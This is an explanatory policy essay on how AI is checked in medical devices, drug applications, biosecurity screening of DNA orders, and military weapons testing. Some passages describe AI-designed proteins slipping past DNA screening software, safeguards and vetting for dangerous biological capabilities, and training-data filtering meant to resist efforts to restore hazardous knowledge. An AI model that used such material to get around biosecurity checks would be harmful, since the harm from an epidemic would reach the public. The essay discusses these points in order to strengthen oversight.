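A manufacturer normally needs a new FDA submission before it significantly changes a medical device, as McDermott+'s *FDA Issues Final Guidance on PCCPs for AI-Enabled Devices* explains. This works for a hip implant, but a company that retrains its software every quarter would have to wait for the FDA each time or leave known faults in place.

In 2022 Congress gave the FDA another option, the predetermined change control plan, which lets it approve a device and a set of future changes together. The FDA finalised its guidance on these plans for AI in December 2024, and the current version dates from August 2025. In *Small Change*, Baumhardt (2025) noted that the final text stayed close to the draft but widened the scope from machine learning to AI in general.

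According to the FDA's *Marketing Submission Recommendations for a Predetermined Change Control Plan* (2025), a plan should describe the intended changes to the device, the method for developing, testing and releasing them, and their likely effects. Once the FDA authorises the plan, the company can make those changes without another submission, but it can't use a plan to change what the device is for.

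Suppose the FDA has cleared software that flags possible collapsed lungs on adults' chest X-rays, so that a radiologist looks at those images first. The plan lets the company retrain the software on images from more brands of scanner. The company must test each new version on fresh images, including 500 with a collapsed lung and 2,000 without. For a version to pass, the 95% confidence interval for the share of collapsed lungs it catches must lie entirely above 87%, and the interval for its false-alarm rate must lie entirely below 10%.

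| Proposed update | Collapsed lungs caught | False alarms | What the company may do |
|---|---|---|---|
| Retrain on two new scanner brands | 460 of 500 (92%, interval 89 to 94%) | 140 of 2,000 (7%, interval 6 to 8%) | Release it under the plan |
| Retrain on a third brand | 445 of 500 (89%, interval 86 to 91%) | 140 of 2,000 (7%, interval 6 to 8%) | Keep the old version and try again |
| Let the first update clear normal X-rays without a radiologist | 460 of 500 | 140 of 2,000 | Apply to the FDA |

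The last update needs no retraining, but it is the only one that has to go back to the FDA, because under the new use nobody would catch the 8% of collapsed lungs that the software misses. Until now, a radiologist has eventually looked at every X-ray and could catch those cases.

Under a plan, the FDA still has a veto, but over the method and before anyone knows the results. The company does the testing, and the FDA doesn't see the figures before each release, so an inadequate version could pass by luck. A version that really catches only 87% of collapsed lungs has about a 2.5% chance of passing that part of the test. If the company tried 20 such versions and the results were independent, there would be about a 40% chance that at least one passed. A good plan therefore limits the number of attempts or requires the company to report all of them.

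Under US law, a company seeking clearance on the grounds that its product is equivalent to this one must compare it with the version the FDA reviewed, not a version updated under the plan. Without this rule, each new product could move a little further from anything the FDA had examined.

Plans also carry over the weaknesses of the original review. The research on recalls found that many AI devices reached the market without a reported clinical study, so a plan may preserve a standard of performance that nobody has shown in patients. Tinglong Dai, who worked on one of the recall studies, suggested to MedTech Dive that the FDA could revoke a clearance after five years if there was still no public clinical data, later validation or proof that the device worked in practice.

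### Software that escapes review

Since 2016, US law has excluded some programs that advise doctors from the definition of a medical device, so they don't go through FDA review. To qualify, a program must not analyse scans or similar signals, and it must show doctors enough of its reasoning that they needn't rely mainly on its advice.

The FDA widened this gap in January 2026, when it revised its guidance on *Clinical Decision Support Software*. Under the 2022 version, a program that offered a doctor several suitable treatments could qualify for the exclusion, but one that recommended a single treatment could not. The FDA now generally won't enforce its device rules against a program that recommends a single treatment if only one option is clinically appropriate and the program meets the other conditions. Developers therefore no longer have an incentive to add worse options to the list.

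In effect, the doctor reviews the program's advice for each patient. Suppose the program gives bad advice for 20 patients in 1,000. A doctor who spots three-quarters of the errors lets five through, but one who has come to trust the program and spots only a quarter lets 15 through. The exemption applies in both cases.

An exemption from review can also remove some of the substitutes for it. For example, the duty to report injuries and malfunctions doesn't apply to software outside the definition of a device, so the FDA may learn of a dangerous program only if a hospital or patient chooses to report it. The remaining substitutes are the hospital's own monitoring and the threat of a lawsuit.

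### AI evidence in drug applications

Drug companies use AI to select patients for trials, read tissue slides and inspect vials. The FDA still decides whether to approve the drug, but it needs to know how much to trust the AI's output. The FDA's *Considerations for the Use of Artificial Intelligence to Support Regulatory Decision-Making* (January 2025) proposes a method for judging this.

Faegre Drinker (2025) describes the method as a seven-step process. The company states the question it wants to answer and then the model's exact role in answering it, which the FDA calls the context of use. It then assesses the model's risk, which depends on how much the decision relies on the model and how serious a wrong decision would be. The company plans tests to match that risk, runs them, documents the results and decides whether the model is good enough for the role.

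Two of the FDA's examples show how the risk assessment works. In one, a drug can cause a life-threatening reaction, and a model alone decides which trial participants can go home without overnight monitoring. The model risk is high because a mistake could kill someone and nothing else would catch it. In the other, a model checks how full each vial of an injectable drug is. The volume matters to patients, but the manufacturer also measures a sample of vials before releasing a batch, so the risk is lower.

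A company whose model falls short can test it further, or add other evidence so that less depends on the model. In the first example, the company might keep every participant overnight until the model has a longer record.

IntuitionLabs' *FDA AI Credibility Framework* (2026), updated in October, still describes the FDA's guidance as a non-binding draft, and companies may use other approaches that satisfy the law. The lack of a final text matters less here than for bank models, because a company needs the FDA's approval to sell a drug anyway, and the FDA can withhold it if the model is unconvincing.

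The FDA's draft guidance doesn't cover AI used to discover drugs, as Hogan Lovells' *FDA unveils long-awaited guidance on AI use* points out. For patients, that is reasonable, since a molecule proposed by a model still has to go through laboratory tests and clinical trials. But trials examine only the molecules a company wants to sell, so they don't check what else the model could design, or for whom.

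### Why the check moves away from the model

The case for review is especially strong for a model that could help someone start an epidemic, because the harm would be irreversible. If the developer has published the model's weights (the numbers that determine how it behaves), nobody can recall the copies.

Reviewing the model itself is hard because the reviewer would have to judge what a malicious expert could get from it, including after modifying it, without running the dangerous experiment that would settle the question. Ziosi, Plueckebaum and colleagues (2026) found in *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management* that methods for anticipating misuse are still immature, particularly for models whose abilities depend on the tools connected to them.

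Turning a design into a living agent usually requires physical material. RAND's *Cost–benefit analysis for synthetic nucleic acid screening in the European Union* calls DNA synthesis a critical point of control because it is where a digital design becomes biological material. An order for DNA is also much easier to examine than a model, since it comes from a particular customer and specifies a sequence, and the supplier can refuse it. Screening these orders is still a form of review before use, but the AI itself may never be examined.

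### Screening DNA orders in the United States

A supplier that screens its orders uses software to compare each sequence with those of known pathogens and toxins. Its staff also confirm who the customer is. If the software flags an order, they find out whether the customer has a legitimate reason for it, as a vaccine laboratory may well have.

Nucleic acid screening in the United States began as voluntary guidance in 2010. *The Evolution of the United States Nucleic Acid Screening Policies* (2026) recounts how it later became a condition of federal research funding, until an executive order in May 2025 left its future uncertain. The order required agencies to revise or replace the existing framework, which they did 15 months after the deadline.

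NTI's *New U.S. DNA screening policy covers federal grantees. What about everyone else?* describes the replacement policy, which appeared on 5 November 2026. Anyone who receives federal money for life sciences research may buy synthetic DNA, RNA and benchtop synthesizers (machines that make DNA in the user's laboratory) only from certified suppliers. These suppliers must use NIST-verified software to screen every order of 50 or more nucleotides, the units of DNA. They must also check their customers, report suspicious orders and keep records for at least eight years. The policy takes effect in stages, the last in October 2027.

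This is certification with two features that the weaker schemes lacked. First, NIST will test screening software and suppliers with simulated dangerous orders, whereas the old framework relied on suppliers' own statements. The engineering colleges in Gujarat exposed false pollution readings in a similar way, by taking the readings again. Second, buyers have a strong reason to insist on the certificate. A violation can immediately end their funding and bar them from federal grants for up to five years, and one researcher's purchase can count against a whole university.

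The rule for benchtop synthesizers is particularly strict because no supplier sees what their owners make. A new machine must not run any job that a verified screener hasn't authorised, with limited exceptions for offline use.

Biologists who study these risks welcomed the policy but found gaps in it. *美国出台监管合成DNA的新规定* (王, 2026), a Chinese account of reporting by the journal Science, quotes Drew Endy of Stanford calling the move from voluntary screening to verified screening real progress. Kevin Esvelt of MIT expected the policy to make misuse harder, but thought some of its wording was vague and worried about sequences too short to require screening. Gigi Gronvall of Johns Hopkins pointed out that it doesn't cover the many benchtop machines already in use. The policy encourages but doesn't require manufacturers to buy these machines back or offer trade-ins. Biologists can also alter an organism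 without ordering its DNA from anyone.

Funding is another weakness. NIST has to write the standards, maintain the list of dangerous sequences and run the tests, but its duties are "subject to the availability of funding". If it can't afford to test suppliers often, the scheme could gradually return to trusting their word.

The policy doesn't cover privately funded laboratories, companies or individuals, which is its largest gap. A supplier that sells to both covered and private customers may decide to screen everyone, but one that sells only to private customers has little reason to pay for screening. RAND notes that suppliers bear the cost, while society as a whole benefits. Liability can't easily correct this, because the damage from an epidemic would exceed any supplier's assets.

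Careful suppliers would gain from a rule that bound their competitors too, and NTI reports that major US synthesis companies have endorsed legislation covering the entire market. GEN's *Open Letter* (2026) reproduces a June 2026 letter in which researchers, technologists and former White House officials called for mandatory screening. Bills are pending in both houses of Congress. If neither passes before the current Congress ends in early January 2027, their sponsors will have to reintroduce them.

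### Europe and the rest of the market

The European Union is planning a broader duty, but it is further from taking effect. In its proposed Biotech Act, published by the Council of the EU, the European Commission describes national screening rules as divergent or absent. The Act would make screening mandatory for "biotechnology products of concern" and require suppliers to verify who their customers are and why they need the product, according to IQVIA's *The EU's Biotech Act Proposal* (2026). White & Case's *EU Biotech Act* adds that the duties would extend to benchtop synthesizers and that a new advisory group would monitor emerging risks, including those from AI models used in biology.

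The Biotech Act's screening rules are in the main regulation, which is still a proposal. Cyprus News Agency's *Το Συμβούλιο ΕΕ υιοθέτησε διαπραγματευτική θέση για Οδηγία Ευρωπαϊκής Πράξης για Βιοτεχνολογία* reports that EU ministers agreed their position on an accompanying directive, which covers genetically modified micro-organisms and the processing of organs. Headlines in June 2026, such as Euronews' *EU ministers reach consensus on Biotech Act directive* (2026), could give the impression that the screening rules were nearly settled too.

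American rules may have some effect abroad before then. *Nucleic acid synthesis screening at an inflection point* (Hopkins, 2026) argues that access to the US market could spread screening through economic incentives, without a treaty. A European supplier that wants to sell to American universities will need certification under the new policy. Suppliers with few American customers have less incentive to comply, so a treaty or a European law would have to reach them.

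Gaps in coverage matter because a determined buyer can try more than one supplier. *Our work to secure the bioscience supply chain* (Monrad, Schmitt and Alexanian, 2026) sets out the biosecurity funder Sentinel Bio's goals for 2030, which are for more than 80% of companies to screen orders and customers and for 90% of providers to recognise dangerous sequences in realistic tests. If exactly 80% of companies screened and 90% of those recognised a dangerous order, 72% of companies would stop it, and a buyer who picked a company at random would have a 28% chance of success.

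If companies only refused suspicious orders, a buyer who tried three companies would have a 63% chance of success. If the first company to refuse also alerted the police, and they acted in time, the chance would stay at 28%. The reporting duty in the US policy may therefore matter as much as the power to refuse. Monrad and colleagues also want to keep bad actors from finding out which companies might let an order through, because anyone who knew could go straight to those companies.

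### Screening when AI can design the sequence

Screening software looks for resemblance to known threats, but AI can produce designs that resemble them less. *Strengthening nucleic acid biosecurity screening against generative protein design tools* (Wittmann et al., Science, October 2025) reports that the software missed some AI-designed versions of dangerous proteins but, after being patched, detected about 97% of those most likely to work.

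The repair is encouraging, but 97% detection still lets some designs through, and the figure applies only to the designs in that study. Later tools may produce designs that the repaired software misses. A certificate for screening software therefore goes out of date for the same reason as a certificate for an AI model, and NIST will have to keep repeating its tests.

Monrad and colleagues, who have championed screening, now think that technical advances have made it insufficient on its own, at least in its usual form. They expect better software and wider coverage to help, but accept that they might one day have to give screening lower priority. Meanwhile, Sentinel Bio is starting to look at other places where a malicious project needs outside help, such as contract laboratories. Gronvall would spend more on vaccines and hospital preparedness, which also help against natural epidemics. *Deterrence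 by Resilience* (Sherwood-Randall, McQuade and colleagues, 2026) similarly combines prevention with detection, attribution and response.

### Access for vetted users

An AI company can also restrict who can use a dangerous capability. It keeps the model on its own servers, blocks certain biological requests from the public, and lifts the block for researchers, such as vaccine developers, whose identity and employer it has verified.

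Anthropic's *Activating AI Safety Level 3 Protections* (2025) announced tighter safeguards for its Claude Opus 4 model, aimed at chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. The company's safety policy at the time allowed trusted users to receive a version with fewer safeguards. Anthropic adopted the protections as a precaution, without having established that the model was dangerous enough to need them. The company made that decision itself, and no outside body could have stopped it from choosing differently.

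Vetting is difficult because almost all applicants are honest. Suppose 100,000 people want access and ten of them intend harm. A check that stops 90% of the dangerous applicants and wrongly rejects 2% of the others would, on average, turn away nine dangerous people and about 2,000 legitimate researchers, and let one dangerous person in. A stricter check might stop 99% of the dangerous applicants and wrongly reject 10% of the rest. It would exclude about 10,000 legitimate researchers and still leave roughly a 10% chance that at least one dangerous person got through.

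Credentials are also a poor guide to intentions. In 2010 the US Justice Department concluded that a scientist at an army biodefence laboratory had sent the anthrax letters that killed five people in 2001. The scientist, who died before any trial, would have passed almost any check of identity and employment. A developer therefore still has to monitor what vetted users do. It can at least cut off their access, whereas a DNA supplier can't take back an order it has shipped.

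All of this depends on the developer keeping control of the model. The vetting protects very little if someone steals the weights or another company publishes an equally capable model.

### Leaving dangerous material out of training

When a developer publishes a model's weights, it can't rely on filters or vetting, because users can remove the filters and nobody checks who downloads the model. The developer can still remove the most dangerous material from the training data to try to keep the model from ever learning it. Unlike most safeguards, this one stays with every copy.

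The most recent figures from a leading developer concern hacking. The Chinese company Moonshot excluded material on cyberattacks when it trained Kimi K3.1 Pro, whose weights it published in November 2026. The Next Web's *Moonshot releases Kimi K3.1 Pro and says it cut its hacking skills* (2026) reports that the exclusion lowered the model's score on a hacking test from 90.5% to 81%. The previous model had scored 33%. Removing the data therefore doubled the model's failure rate, but the model still kept about five-sixths of its improvement over its predecessor.

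The result may be a poor guide to biology. Finding security flaws depends largely on understanding software, which Moonshot wanted its model to do well, and a model can rebuild much of the skill from ordinary programming. Dangerous biology may depend more on specialised facts and laboratory experience that appear in few documents, so removing those documents may be more effective. But a capable model might also fill the gaps by reasoning from ordinary biology, and nobody knows how much it could work out that way.

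The loss of useful capabilities could also differ. Research on how a virus infects cells is useful for vaccines and antiviral drugs, so a broad exclusion would make the model worse at work many biologists want from it, but a narrow one might leave out too little.

Success is also harder to measure than in a hacking test, where the model either breaks into the target computer or doesn't. Nobody can safely run the biological equivalent, so evaluators rely on written questions and harmless laboratory tasks. A model might score worse on those and still help an expert almost as much.

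There is some direct evidence from biology. In *Deep Ignorance*, O'Brien and colleagues (2025) trained small language models with and without text related to biological threats. The filtered models did much worse on questions about that material and no worse on unrelated ones. They also resisted attempts to restore the knowledge through further training on up to 300 million tokens (fragments of words), far more than earlier safeguards had withstood. The models had 6.9 billion parameters, a small fraction of the number in today's leading models, which may be better at inferring information left out of their training data.

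The filtered models could still use dangerous information when someone supplied it, for instance through a search tool. A developer that runs its own model can restrict what the model looks up, but once the weights are public, whoever downloads them decides what it can look up.

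## What stands in for review in defence?

Banks and drug companies answer to an outside regulator, even if it examines little of their AI. The US military sets its own requirements, runs most of its own tests and decides when a weapon is ready. The power to reject a weapon therefore rests with officials inside the Department of Defense, which the Trump administration calls the Department of War.

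### Three checks before a weapon reaches troops

Operational testing shows whether a weapon works for ordinary troops in realistic conditions. The armed services run the tests, and a Pentagon office called the Director, Operational Test and Evaluation (DOT&E) oversees them. By law, DOT&E must approve the operational test plans of all major programmes, according to *Weapon Systems Testing* (2025), a study by Congress's audit agency, GAO. A major programme can't enter full production until DOT&E has reported to the defence secretary and Congress. But the secretary can go ahead with production after a bad report, so DOT&E has no veto.

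The Department of Defense's *Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (2023), usually called Directive 3000.09, gives senior officials a veto over autonomous weapons that can choose and attack targets without further human input once activated. Three officials must approve such a weapon before formal development, and three must approve it again before troops receive it. At the second stage, they check that the tests were realistic, that engineers can reprogram the weapon quickly, and that someone will monitor changes in its surroundings, data and use. A new version with a substantially different algorithm, mission or set of targets needs both approvals again.

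Military lawyers also review new weapons. They ask whether a treaty bans the weapon, whether it causes unnecessary suffering and whether troops can direct it at a military target. A lawful weapon can still kill civilians, because the lawyers judge its intended use and a commander has to judge each attack.

Many weapons don't need senior approval under Department of Defense Directive 3000.09. The directive exempts semi-autonomous weapons, which attack only targets an operator has selected, and supervised systems that defend bases, ships or vehicles against incoming weapons. The deputy secretary can also waive approval when there is an urgent military need. AGORA's *Notification of Waivers Under Department of Defense Directive 3000.09* reproduces a legislative provision on notice of these waivers. Such notice could expose a questionable waiver but not block it.

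The exemption for semi-autonomous weapons matters most for AI that recommends targets. An officer who has to judge 80 recommendations an hour has 45 seconds for each, but the weapon still counts as semi-autonomous as long as the officer selects the targets. CSIS's *Defining Autonomy* argues that the Pentagon should treat the software that assigns targets and directs drones as a weapon in its own right. Just Security's *The Pentagon’s Autonomous Weapons Definitions Don’t Need an Overhaul* favours tightening the existing definitions instead.

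The directive's wording may soon change. On 5 June 2026, President Trump ordered the Pentagon to update the directive within 90 days. The update was still pending in late July, and no new version appears to be public yet, so this section describes the January 2023 rules.

### The January 2026 AI strategy

On 9 January 2026, Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth signed an AI strategy in which the Department of War (2026) argues that the risks of moving too slowly outweigh "the risks of imperfect alignment". The department directs its AI office to get the latest models to troops within 30 days of public release, and makes this a main criterion for buying models. It also creates a monthly "Barrier Removal Board" that can waive any requirement that isn't in a statute, and lists testing and certification among the possible barriers.

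The Pentagon has reason to worry about delay. GAO found that 79 major weapons programmes were expected to take about 12 years on average to deliver their first usable version. GAO thinks that tests, which often get the blame, mostly reveal problems caused by unrealistic plans. If so, cutting the tests would hide the problems without delivering working weapons any sooner.

Thirty days may be long enough to check a model that summarises maintenance records. But the strategy also plans AI agents for work that runs "from campaign planning to kill chain execution", and its 30-day goal doesn't distinguish between these uses. If a realistic test of a targeting assistant took four months and its supplier released a new model every three, the military would never finish testing one model before the next arrived. The government's voluntary pre-release tests wouldn't replace this testing, since they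 concern cyber capability.

The board can't waive the testing that the law requires for major programmes. But Directive 3000.09 is only department policy. It reserves waivers for the deputy secretary, and the strategy leaves open whether the board could grant them too. Arms Control Association's *U.S. Senate Panel Approves AI, Autonomous Weapons Rules* (2026) reports that a Senate committee voted in June to write the directive's review process into law, which would prevent the board from waiving it. The committee's text was a draft, and the annual defence bill had not become law by 8 December, the date on the U.S. House of Representatives' *Michael D. Rogers National Defense Authorization Act for Fiscal Year 2027* (2026).

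Meanwhile, the department has continued to look for ways to speed up approval. In November, Hegseth issued guidance meant to shorten the process for weapons that shoot down drones (Vincent, 2026, *Hegseth issues ‘corrected copy’ of recently unveiled counter-drone guidance*).

### A smaller testing office

In May 2025, Hegseth ordered DOT&E to drop any work that was redundant or not required by law, and to cut its staff. GAO's *Weapon Systems Testing* (2026) examines what followed. Between January and June 2026, the auditors compared staffing records from before and after the order, read documents about the reorganisation, and interviewed officials from the testing office and the departments that carried out the cuts.

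| Unit | Authorised civilian positions, May 2025 | June 2025 | January 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Front office | 17 | 7 | 7 |
| Air warfare | 14 | 4 | 6 |
| Naval warfare | 15 | 6 | 8 |
| Space and strategic warfare | 14 | 3 | 9 |
| Land warfare | 19 | 4 | 5 |
| Cyber | 10 | 5 | 9 |
| Unassigned | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| Total | 89 | 30 | 45 |

The office had 126 authorised positions before the cuts, 106 of them filled, according to Breaking Defense's *Recent DoD changes risk fielding weapons with hidden problems, watchdog warns* (2026). The other 37 positions probably belonged to two directorates that Hegseth's reorganisation abolished. Military Times' *Pentagon’s push to field weapons faster risks outrunning its own oversight* (2026) notes that one of these directorates handled emerging technologies.

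The number of programmes the office oversaw fell from 265 in fiscal 2024 to 173 in fiscal 2025, after staying between 237 and 266 for four years. Some left the list because they had finished testing, merged or ended, so the cuts don't explain the whole fall. Even with the shorter list, the office had almost four programmes for each authorised position, up from about two.

Staff who assess individual programmes told GAO they had been given more programmes, or programmes outside their expertise. They warned of a greater risk that weapons would reach troops with undocumented shortfalls. They also worried that the services could avoid some tests by using the "middle tier" of acquisition, a faster route for building prototypes and getting new weapons to troops. In February 2026 the office was overseeing only 15 of about 110 middle-tier efforts.

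These findings measure lost oversight capacity, not battlefield failures. GAO didn't identify a weapon that had reached troops with a defect the old office would have caught, and the services still run their own tests. The staff who gave the warnings had an interest in the office's size, but the staffing records and the oversight list support their warnings. The Office of Senator Warren (2026) complained in an August letter that the Pentagon had never supplied an analysis to justify the cuts. Hegseth's order had projected savings of $300 million a year.

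### Testing in shorter cycles

A smaller office could still oversee testing well if the tests improved. In its 2025 study, GAO recommended that the Pentagon test early versions of a weapon with the people who will use it, fix any problems and test again, as leading companies do with their products. The Pentagon's policies for software and urgent purchases already included parts of this approach, but its policies for major programmes and the middle tier, which account for most weapons spending, largely didn't. The Pentagon fully accepted seven of GAO's 13 recommendations.

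Users are good at finding faults that are frequent and obvious. A soldier can report after one exercise that a display is confusing or that a stop button is hard to press in gloves. But the soldier is unlikely to encounter a fault that appears once in 20,000 uses, and the people playing the enemy may not think of the tricks a real enemy would try.

Engineers can look for rarer faults with a digital twin, a detailed computer model of the weapon that they update with data from the real one. The twin can simulate a million engagements, and if the weapon fails in none of them, the 3/n rule puts its failure rate below about three in a million. But that bound applies only to situations the twin can simulate. Suppose 1% of real engagements involve something the twin's designers left out, such as a new kind of jamming, and the weapon fails in half of those. Its true failure rate is then 0.5%, more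 than 1,600 times the bound.

User trials and simulations produce evidence before combat, so they can speed up a review without removing anyone's power to refuse. Continuous security authorisation changes the approval itself. Traditionally, an official studies a military computer system's cybersecurity, then authorises it to operate for up to three years. Under a continuous authorisation, developers can release updates without seeking approval for each one, provided that they keep monitoring the system, can respond to attacks and build the software through an approved process.

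This suits software that changes every week. The number of changes may also grow, since the Pentagon adopted procedures for AI-assisted programming in September 2026 (Harper 2026, *Pentagon sets procedures for AI-assisted software development*). But a system can be secure against hackers and still misidentify a bus as a troop carrier. The January strategy also calls for parts of the department to accept each other's authorisations quickly, which avoids duplicate work but lets one official's mistake spread to every unit that relies on that official's authorisation.

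### Limits that work during operation

Another approach is to put limits on a weapon that hold even if it makes poor decisions. Directive 3000.09 requires autonomous weapons to complete an attack within the time and area their commander intended and, if they can't, to stop or ask the operator for more input. The Senate committee's draft adds that operators must be able to intervene and the weapon must record how it selected its targets.

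Such limits resemble the pre-trade limits that could have saved Knight Capital. A drone that can attack only within a given square kilometre for the next 20 minutes can't destroy a village 50 kilometres away, however badly it classifies objects. It can still attack the wrong vehicle inside the square, and if an enemy jams its satellite navigation, it may be unable to locate the square.

Stopping is also less safe in war than in trading. A broker whose system halts loses some business, but a ship's defensive gun that must wait for permission to fire may let a missile through. Designers have to decide in advance whether firing wrongly or failing to fire is the worse error, and the answer may differ between a crowded shipping lane and a fleet under attack.

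### Learning from combat in Ukraine

Ukraine has relied more than most countries on feedback from the front. Its battlefield software, Delta, began in 2016 as a digital map that volunteers made to show soldiers in the Donbas what was in front of them. CSIS says developers added functions as troops needed them, including identifying friendly forces, keeping drones out of each other's way and using AI to analyse live video. Delta now helps coordinate about 400 types of drone. The US Army secretary has told senators that it connects every Ukrainian drone, sensor and weapon in one network, while American systems are fragmented.

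Delta is good evidence that soldiers' feedback can make software useful. It's weaker evidence about safety, because CSIS doesn't report how often Delta misidentified a target or whether feedback reduced such errors. American forces may find the method hard to copy, because Ukrainian developers work close to the fighting and a country fighting for survival will accept risks that a peacetime army would not. The Senate Appropriations Committee's *Explanatory Statement for the Department of Defense Appropriations Bill, 2027* criticises the "slow and incomplete" application of battlefield lessons to US training and doctrine.

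Combat can reveal a change that no earlier test could have found. Daniel Patt of the Hudson Institute told Congress in March 2024 that Excalibur, a satellite-guided artillery shell, hit its targets about 70% of the time when Ukraine first used it, but only 6% of the time after six weeks of Russian jamming. At that rate, gunners would need about 17 shells for each hit instead of one or two. A unit that watched where its shells landed could notice the drop quickly, because at a 70% hit rate the chance of five straight misses is only about 1 in 400.

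Excalibur doesn't use AI to choose targets, but an enemy would have the same incentive to defeat an image classifier. A wrongly chosen target may be harder to notice than a missed one. On 29 August 2021 an American drone strike in Kabul killed ten civilians, seven of them children. Military leaders at first defended the strike as a successful attack on a terrorist, and admitted the mistake 19 days later, after journalists had investigated. People chose that target, but software trained on the military's initial account would have learned that the choice was correct.

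### The Patriot shootdowns of 2003

The Patriot air-defence system shows how dangerous learning in the field can be. Patriot's software classifies objects on radar, and in automatic mode it can fire on those it identifies as threats unless the crew intervenes. During the invasion of Iraq in 2003, Patriot batteries shot down two friendly aircraft and killed three airmen.

On 23 March a battery destroyed a British Tornado returning to its base in Kuwait. The British board of inquiry's report, published in 2004, concluded that the system had misidentified the aircraft as a missile that homes in on radar. The criteria for recognising such missiles were too broad, and the Tornado's signal identifying it as friendly had probably failed. The crew had about a minute to decide, with little outside information because the battery was operating without its full communications equipment. Their training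 had focused on recognising threats in general and included little on spotting false alarms.

Soon afterwards another Patriot radar locked on to an American F-16, whose pilot fired at the radar. Nobody was hurt. On 2 April, ten days after the loss of the Tornado, Patriot missiles destroyed a US Navy F/A-18 that the system had misidentified as a ballistic missile.

A precaution adopted in the meantime hadn't worked. Paul Scharre, a former Pentagon official who helped write the original Directive 3000.09, recounts in *Army of None* (2018) that crews kept their launchers on standby to prevent automatic firing. When a false missile track appeared, an officer ordered the launchers made ready. The system was still in automatic mode, so it fired.

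In 2005 the Defense Science Board, which advises the Pentagon, reported on Patriot's performance. It found that the system's operation was largely automatic and that the army had trained operators to trust the software. It also found that Patriot's equipment for identifying friendly aircraft performed poorly. Many training exercises had already shown this, and the board was puzzled that nobody had fixed the problem.

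A larger trial might not have produced a shootdown. Coalition aircraft made about 41,000 flights in the war, so the two losses amount to one per 20,500 flights. If every flight carried the same risk, a trial with 1,000 flights would have had only about a 5% chance of including a shootdown. But the exercises had revealed the identification problem, so a reviewer with a veto could have required a repair before the war, even without seeing a shootdown.

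A veto would also have been risky, because a battery held back for repairs couldn't have protected anyone from missiles. The board judged that Patriot had intercepted eight Iraqi ballistic missiles and probably a ninth. A narrower condition, such as forbidding automatic fire where friendly aircraft were flying and few missiles were expected, might have kept most of that protection.

Patriot ran on conventional software, so investigators could read its criteria and see that they were too broad. A neural network has no written criteria, so the cause would be harder to find and correct within ten days. The trust and time pressure that led the crews to accept the system's mistakes would be much the same with a neural network. Today, Patriot would probably be exempt from the senior approvals in Directive 3000.09 because it is a supervised system that defends bases, but it would still need testing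 and a legal review.

### Why lawsuits and insurance carry little weight

In most industries, a company that kills people by mistake can expect to pay damages. The US government can be sued only with its consent, and it has not consented to claims arising from combat in wartime. A 1950 Supreme Court decision also generally bars service members from suing it for injuries connected with their service.

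Contractors have a separate defence against liability. *Boyle v. United Technologies*, which the Supreme Court decided in 1988, concerned a Marine helicopter pilot who drowned after a crash because, his father argued, the escape hatch opened the wrong way. The court held that a manufacturer is not liable for a design defect if the government approved reasonably precise specifications, the equipment met them, and the manufacturer disclosed any dangers it knew of and the government didn't. The last condition gives companies a reason to disclose the dangers they know of, but little reason to look for others.

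The defence may protect AI developers less well, because a court might doubt that officials approved precise specifications for a commercial model that the Pentagon bought within 30 days of its release. But a court may also dismiss victims' claims because the harm happened in combat. In July 1988 the crew of the US warship *Vincennes*, which used the Aegis combat system, mistook an Iranian airliner for a fighter and shot it down, killing all 290 people on board. Relatives of some victims sued both the government and companies that had helped to build Aegis. In 1992 a federal appeals court dismissed all the claims because the shootdown had happened in combat. The US government paid compensation in a later settlement with Iran, but the companies' liability never came to trial.

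Because contractors face so little liability, insurers have little to cover. Ordinary commercial policies also exclude war damage, so insurers have no reason to inspect a targeting system when they will never pay for its worst failures. For unusually hazardous work, the government can promise to cover a contractor's losses. Taxpayers then bear the risk, and the contractor has no premium to reduce by making its product safer.

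Contractors still risk losing future orders if a weapon fails. That risk gives them a reason to fix faults that endanger American troops, whom the buyer represents. It does less to protect foreign civilians, who have no say in the next contract.

### What secrecy does to audits and reports

An auditor of a military system needs a security clearance, a secure place to work and permission to see the data. Few specialists in AI evaluation have all three. GAO found that even DOT&E's oversight of classified programmes had been hampered by cuts to its secure workspace. The office's access to test data was also disrupted for about two months when work on a support contract stopped during the reorganisation.

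Some secrecy is necessary. NOTUS's *The U.S. Military's AI Policy Is Up For Debate* mentions AI-powered systems used in large operations in Venezuela and Iran. A public report that such a system mistakes wet camouflage netting for foliage would help other users, but it would also show an enemy how to hide. Yet in an internal memo, the Pentagon blamed outdated classification procedures for "dysfunction", according to Lawrence (2026), in *Pentagon launches pilot program that will use AI to manage sensitive information*.

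Secrecy also weakens the methods that made other audits honest. Independent engineers could retest factory emissions in Gujarat, and journalists can compare a company's claims with its customers' experience. A classified test result may have only a few readers, most of whom work for the organisation that wants the weapon. Congress is the main exception, because DOT&E must send it an annual report, most recently the *FY 2025 Annual Report* (2026), and cleared members and staff can see classified findings.

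Incident reports can be useful without becoming public. The Senate committee's draft would create a repository of failures, unintended behaviour and near misses in military AI and autonomous weapons. A classified version could be used to warn every unit that has the same system, and perhaps allies who fly near it. But reporting alone is not enough, because the army already knew from exercises that Patriot struggled to recognise friendly aircraft. An official would also have to either order a repair or approve in writing the weapon's continued use without it.
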